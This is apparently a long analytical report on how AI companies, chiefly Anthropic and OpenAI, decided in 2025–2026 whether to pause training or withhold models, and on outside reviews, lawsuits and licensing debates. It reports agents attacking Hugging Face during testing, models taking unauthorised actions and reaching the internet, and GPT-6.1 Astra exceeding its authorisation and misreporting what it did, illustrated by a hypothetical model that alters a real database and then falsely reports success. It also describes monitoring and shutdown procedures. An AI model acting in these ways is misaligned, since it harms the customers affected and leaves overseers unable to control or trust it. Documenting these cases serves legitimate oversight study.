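OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar incidents at other laboratories support the first point, but they would not excuse OpenAI if it had misled people about its own. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

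Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it found that they had misled a million customers and counted each customer as one violation, they would owe $5 billion.

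Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. A court-ordered change could affect future releases more than a fine would. For example, a judge might require OpenAI to prove that its test systems are isolated before it resumes certain experiments. This would be similar to requiring a licence, but it would apply to only one company and only after an attack.

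At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes Florida's case as the first by a state. Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If any of these cases reaches trial, lawyers may get to question the people who reviewed a launch and read what they wrote at the time. A reviewer's written objection could then cost the company money, which gives executives a reason to take it seriously, but also a reason to prefer that reviewers object by phone instead of in writing.

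### Arguments over outside approval

One argument for requiring a licence is that a company earns all the revenue from releasing a model early, while other people suffer much of the harm if it goes wrong. Requiring every developer to have a licence would also reduce the pressure to launch before rivals do. Governments also have information that companies lack. OpenAI concedes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nobody can fully study how AI might help build nuclear weapons without classified information.

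Critics of licensing can reply that officials would not know what to test. Even METR could not reliably estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. An official would have to guess, probably cautiously, because people blame regulators more readily for a disaster than for delaying a useful product. Large companies could also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and a government could use its power over releases to punish a company it disliked.

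A 90-day review of each model would also create a backlog, with about seven models waiting at any time at Google's pace of releases in autumn 2026. Officials could exempt minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and OpenAI thought the update that made its model flatter users was minor.

A licence to release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI had not released the agents involved. Preventing it would have required rules about training and testing, which would govern much more of a company's daily work.

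Official approval can also protect the makers of a harmful product, as it did with leaded petrol, so a licence for AI would need an expiry date. Licensing would be easiest to justify for the few models that their own developers rate as capable of causing a catastrophe. For those models, a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a month's delay, and the developer has already done much of the testing an official would want.

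## Anthropic from start-up to public company, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic has long asked governments to regulate AI, but it has not needed their approval to release its models, so it has set most of the limits on those releases itself. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. They left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about how carefully to develop and sell powerful AI. In November 2026 Anthropic became a public company, with shareholders who expect it to keep growing.

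Amodei (2026) explains his "Race to the Top" strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: Anthropic adopts a careful practice, job candidates and customers choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works better if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore loses some of the influence that is supposed to justify building a model when it holds that model back.

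### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it inside the company. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI and had preferred to use the model for safety research. The company began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, largely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT, reportedly in a hurry because of rumours about Claude.

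Anthropic had no published release policy in 2022, so its leaders used their own judgment when they delayed Claude's release. They worried less about any particular danger to users than about how a release would affect other companies, a concern that mattered much less once a rival had launched. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to be first and probably a lot of money. But it had no paying customers for Claude yet, which made the decision easier than it would be four years later.

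### Thresholds, safeguards and signatures

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three months before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic (2026) describes its rules as "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to use a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

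If Anthropic had trained Heron, the imaginary model, under this policy, staff would have had to assess it fully once it had about four times the "effective compute" of the last model they had assessed, or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with better training methods. If Heron could significantly help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, it would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, which meant better protection of its weights against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide these safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

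The chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes release decisions together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, took that job in October 2024. Under the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the officer's duties include approving releases, so Kaplan could apparently stop a release by withholding approval. But the policy does not say what happens if he and Amodei disagree, and an employee is in a weak position to refuse his chief executive for long.

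The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a group of five people with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent.

The Trust mainly has power over who sits on the board. Neither the Trust nor the board normally votes on a launch. The chief executive and the officer decide and then inform the directors and trustees, so a director or trustee who objects has to ask them to reverse the decision. A Trust that chose most of the directors could in principle have the chief executive replaced, but that is a drastic way to stop a launch, and when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they could not make the dismissal last.

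In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which the board was supposed to approve, and instead required its testers to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. The board no longer had to approve tests, a technical job it was probably not well placed to do, and the burden of proof moved to the people who wanted to launch with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also began assessing post-training improvements every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

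### Claude Opus 4 and the doubtful threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. Staff had been able to clearly rule out that earlier models would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They could not do so for Opus 4, and under Anthropic's policy that was enough to justify the safeguards, even though the company had not established that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ASL-2 safeguards.

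The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says it developed them because it had to comply with its own policy. This is fairly good evidence that a written threshold can make a company do safety work it might otherwise have put off.

The episode is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up a launch. The company already had the safeguards and later said their costs were reasonable, so it could follow the policy and still sell the model. A model that needed safeguards nobody knew how to build would have been a harder test.

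Anthropic's testers also found that waiting for better evidence did not settle how risky a model was. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

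### The promise to pause

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted that voluntary rules would work only until competition took over near human-level AI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The news site Firstpost quoted a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

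In its longer explanation, Anthropic said the old policy could have made the world less safe. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, which weakened the case for new laws, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth.

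The company also doubted that it could meet its future requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic replaced the promise with separate statements of what it planned to do and what it thought the whole industry should do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

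Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, roughly one that could make two years' worth of earlier AI progress in a year. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control, in which case it must match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is under most pressure to hurry. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it relax existing safeguards, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on its rivals from the beginning.

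| Question | Before 24 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A large increase in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | A regular risk report, with a published discussion when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model in between |
| Who produces the evidence? | Mainly Anthropic's staff | Staff, whose work separate internal reviewers check, and outside reviewers in some cases |
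| How long do they have? | No published minimum | No published minimum before release, and outside reviewers have about 30 days to comment on a risk report |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, but the board and the Trust must also approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
| Who can overrule a refusal? | Nobody while required safeguards were missing, unless the board changed the policy | The policy does not say |

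The board and the Trust must now both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. This power is close to a veto, but they can use it only if the executives acknowledge that the argument plays a major part.

Many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not one that would interfere much with its business. A more sympathetic post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that such policies could still influence regulation without being ironclad, because lawmakers might treat common industry practice as a minimum.

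Anthropic's account of the testing problem is convincing, and the company announced the change openly. But a promise to pause matters mainly in the rare case when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic said it feared having to stop while less careful companies went on, but that this had not yet happened. The company removed the promise before anyone could find out whether it would keep its word. It then revised the policy four more times by July, according to its list of versions, so anyone checking a particular launch first has to find out which rules applied that month.

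### Fable for the public, Mythos for a few

By then Anthropic had another alternative to releasing a model to everyone or withholding it. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. With the next generation, it began releasing the same model to the public as Fable and to approved customers, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

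A reviewer who must either release a model or withhold it will be under great pressure to release it. Dividing the model into two versions, Mythos and the publicly released Fable, lets her refuse the most dangerous uses without withholding the product. But only filters separate the two versions. Anyone who gets past them has something close to Mythos, so the safety of the public release depends on how good the filters are.

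Restricting customers also does not control what a model does before release. In late July 2026 Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

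In this case, safety work clearly interfered with Anthropic's business, more than critics had expected in February. Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its broad promise to do so. It also decided for itself how long to pause and when the safety work was good enough.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic's revised policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers highly capable models and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic began trying out such reviews before the policy required them. METR first examined the company's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's report did not adequately support the claim.

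Reviewers' access varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and METR said its conclusions had not changed. Still, when a company can veto a review of itself, readers must wonder whether other reviews went unpublished.

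METR's next investigation, which was much more extensive, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for releases because a company that improves its models faster has less time to test each one before the next is ready. METR's reviewers spent about eleven weeks inside the company, until 29 October 2026, doing the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

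METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier results had been understated or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

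Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the problem worse. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

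The best argument for giving reviewers access came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of progress. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company added that it was plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

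Both versions could be honest accounts of an uncertain number close to 2, but the public one was more reassuring. The private version also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with its regular staff, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. No one has publicly reported an objection in this case.

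### What Anthropic told investors

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, so its admissions there deserve more weight than statements in a blog post. Lawyers also list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the warnings deserve less weight.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November,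 Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had seen in current ones.

The day before, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The February version of the policy would not have required it to wait. Under that version, a highly capable model can lead to an outside review, but Anthropic must delay only if one of two conditions about rivals is met. In 2023, the policy would have required a pause if a model reached a threshold without the necessary safeguards.

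The filings also show the financial risk of a long release delay. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast, which probably means selling better models. These figures fit Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the first filing, that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

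On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It said Anthropic warned the public about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers wanted AI development to slow down and others to speed up, so the statement is good evidence of distrust but weak evidence of what Anthropic should have done instead.

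Anthropic sold its shares the next day anyway. It raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### The pauses of November 2026

Eleven days later Anthropic did slow down by itself. In September Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January.

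Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as saying that six weeks was "very substantial" when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

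The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one large training run but did not stop research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

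Lifland expected more from the waiting period, estimating that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the same group's model of AI progress, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

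These estimates measure when dangerous abilities arrive, but Amodei said the training run was delayed to make the next model harder to steal and better behaved. If engineers close a serious security hole in those six weeks, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Nobody outside Anthropic has estimated that benefit, and doing so may be impossible without knowing how secure the weights were before.

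Some critics thought the whole package was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, returned to his earlier comparison of AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's opposition to weakening state laws and companies' legal liability, but considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

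Others doubted that the training delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and switched its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators working inside the company could settle the question more reliably, if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

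The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. A delay lasting into the spring would better show how patient investors are.

The pause in general releases is closer to what happened in 2022 than anything Anthropic had done since. It could cost the company much more this time, because it now has enormous bills to pay and customers waiting for new models. But Fable 5.2 is still on sale, and the pause leaves room for restricted releases like Mythos.

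In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would give the government a defined procedure for blocking the release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Congress has not passed such a law. Until it does, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide for themselves when the filters are good enough to resume.

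## OpenAI's halted training and withheld model, 2026

Before Anthropic announced its November 2026 pauses, OpenAI had interrupted its most advanced training twice and withheld a model it had planned to sell. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran mainly on a research model the company never meant to release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
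| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and slowed work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said it had to go beyond its Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |
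| 20 September | Began a second pause, which lasted until 1 October |
| 22 September | Released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November | Published a procedure with a safety review before each wider use of a model |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The August pause

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Critical is the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed its work on Astra and voluntarily told the White House that the release would be delayed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

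On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The two-week pause applied to the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

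OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training to secure its training systems after that incident. The attack was evidently one reason for the pause, and Astra's test results were another.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) summarised the announcement as an admission that the company's safety rules were outdated, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported a rewrite. OpenAI used milder words. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, which it had last replaced 16 months earlier.

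The framework had a gap. Its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, and for most models the main decision comes before release, but the harm in July came from a model's actions while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs, and had not covered all training in which models used tools.

Under one new rule, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule changed the burden of proof, because a pause doesn't require anyone to prove that the model is doing something dangerous.

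It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its old rule, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical four days later, when it said the safeguards were good enough for release. Because the rating came only then, OpenAI could argue that the rule never required a full halt. But it had slowed down while the evidence was still preliminary, which a company looking for loopholes would not have done.

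### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the rating. Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and during the test it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

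OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap". Even a short delay therefore had a commercial cost. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay was because the original release date was unclear.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses could use Astra at first. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to add vetted defenders later. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to deal with the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI warned customers that these safeguards would sometimes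 interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI had also designed a test based on the July incident, which gave models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and emphasised how well it stayed within its permitted limits. Within four weeks, the company withheld Astra's successor because it did worse at staying within those limits.

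### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, states that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

The rule announced in August required staff to pause a training run within half an hour of an alarm unless they could show that the alarm was false. Staff took much longer than that to pause this run, though this alarm may have fallen outside the rule. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it does not shorten the time people take to give the order.

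OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had also disclosed other cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation.

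Customers would hardly have noticed this pause, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days after it began. Pausing training delays future products, but a company that withholds a model loses sales it was about to make.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model could do without human help.

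The Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorisation and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

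A programming assistant could fail both tests in a single task. Suppose a customer asks Heron, the imaginary model, to fix a fault in a copy of her company's database. Heron can't get the copy to work, so it finds a password in another file and changes the real database instead. It then reports that it fixed the copy. This second failure stops the customer from discovering the damage done by the first.

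Persistence makes both failures more likely, but it also makes a model useful. Jain told the Associated Press that the new model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Beaumont attributed the concerns to the company's own researchers. Jain announced and defended the decision, but OpenAI has not said who made it. Under the April 2025 policy, Altman or someone he had chosen was responsible for the decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. It is also unknown whether the board's Safety and Security Committee asked for a delay, as it had twice before.

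OpenAI has not published the scores or said how bad a score would have to be to stop a launch. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not defined scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents behave in groups, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

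Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was a repaired version or a separate model. If it was a repaired version, OpenAI lost only a month or two. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failures, so a better score for GPT-6.2 Astra would need to be confirmed on tests its trainers had not used.

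OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for being worse than GPT-6 Astra, which may itself have been too willing to exceed its authority. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK AI Security Institute published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations.

### Why OpenAI withheld it

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a major product after disappointing safety tests, though critics had complained for years that its reviewers could not stop anything. In April 2025 the company had overruled testers whose doubts about a GPT-4o update were only impressions. This time researchers had scores for the behaviour that worried them, and the company acted on those scores. It announced the decision the day before Altman was due to speak at its annual developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been welcome.

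This is good evidence that safety tests can now change a release decision at OpenAI. It doesn't establish that anyone holds a veto, because there is no public sign that an executive wanted to launch the model and was stopped. OpenAI also had little commercial need to release the model, since it had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks and had released two cheaper models the week before.

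OpenAI may also have withheld the model for purely commercial reasons. Businesses don't want an agent that uses their accounts without permission and misreports what it has done, so a manager who cared only about revenue might have withheld it to protect Codex's reputation. But companies often sell unreliable products and fix them later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. Errors do more harm when a model can act, so by 2026 the same fault could reasonably have become unacceptable both to people concerned with safety and to people concerned with sales.

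Political pressure was high. Members of Congress had been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill since at least August (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). AI executives, including Brockman, were due at the White House the day after the announcement. The Journal published the story first, but Jain had spoken to the newspaper, so OpenAI may still have chosen the timing. OpenAI also published an essay on stricter safety documents that day, so it was evidently willing to be seen as cautious.

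Lawyers advising OpenAI would have had their own reason to oppose release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had damaged a customer's systems, the customer's lawyers could have asked for the tests that predicted the damage. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack only in November, but the company had known since July that such a suit was possible.

These explanations are compatible. The test results probably gave OpenAI its reason, while unhappy customers, watchful politicians and the recent launch of GPT-6 Astra made it easier to act on them. OpenAI's reviewers would face a harder decision over a reliable model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people, because the sales staff would then argue for releasing it.

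### A review before each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a new procedure that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, safety reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

Suppose OpenAI were developing a model called Heron. During research, its staff would train and test the model in isolation. Before letting other employees use it for real work, they would check how well it respected its limits and how easily people could monitor it. They would test for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction, and replay old Codex sessions to see how Heron behaved on ordinary tasks. If it passed, employees would get a version with much the same misuse filters as the later public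 version.

Internal deployment is a large step. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in ordinary staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and source code, and some of the systems the model runs on. A serious mistake at this stage could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and check its next model.

Before releasing Heron to the public, OpenAI would run a wider set of safety tests and automated attacks, and reviewers would re-examine the alarms raised during its weeks or months of staff use. If Heron were among the most capable models, outside groups would test it too.

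OpenAI had begun reviewing models at an earlier stage before it published the full procedure. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that employees could not use the model until it had gone through that evaluation. In May, the company's Frontier Governance Framework still covered internal use only in some cases.

The company gives several reasons for being strict at the research stage. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training. Researchers also use them on a scale that few customers could match. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. During training, a model takes too many actions for people to review each one. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on a model's good intentions alone to prevent harm.

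Earlier reviews give staff less evidence, because a half-trained model reveals less than a finished one, and a company that frequently releases models must find people to conduct the extra reviews. But with each week of monitored staff use, reviewers learn more about how the model behaves on real work.

It is less clear who can refuse. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decision at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, but neither body's approval is described as required. The committee's agreement with Delaware lets it halt a model's release, but the published wording does not make clear whether it could also withhold a model from OpenAI's own employees.

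The advisory group does have one clear power, which is to settle disagreements about whether to publish an incident. Any employee can propose that the company disclose one. This could matter more than it seems, because executives have less reason to ignore a warning if the public may later read about it.

### Safety cases

OpenAI eventually wants to base these reviews on safety cases like those used in aviation. On 28 September it wrote that AI companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered some early guidelines on safeguards, daily operations and incident investigations, and said it was still working on a framework.

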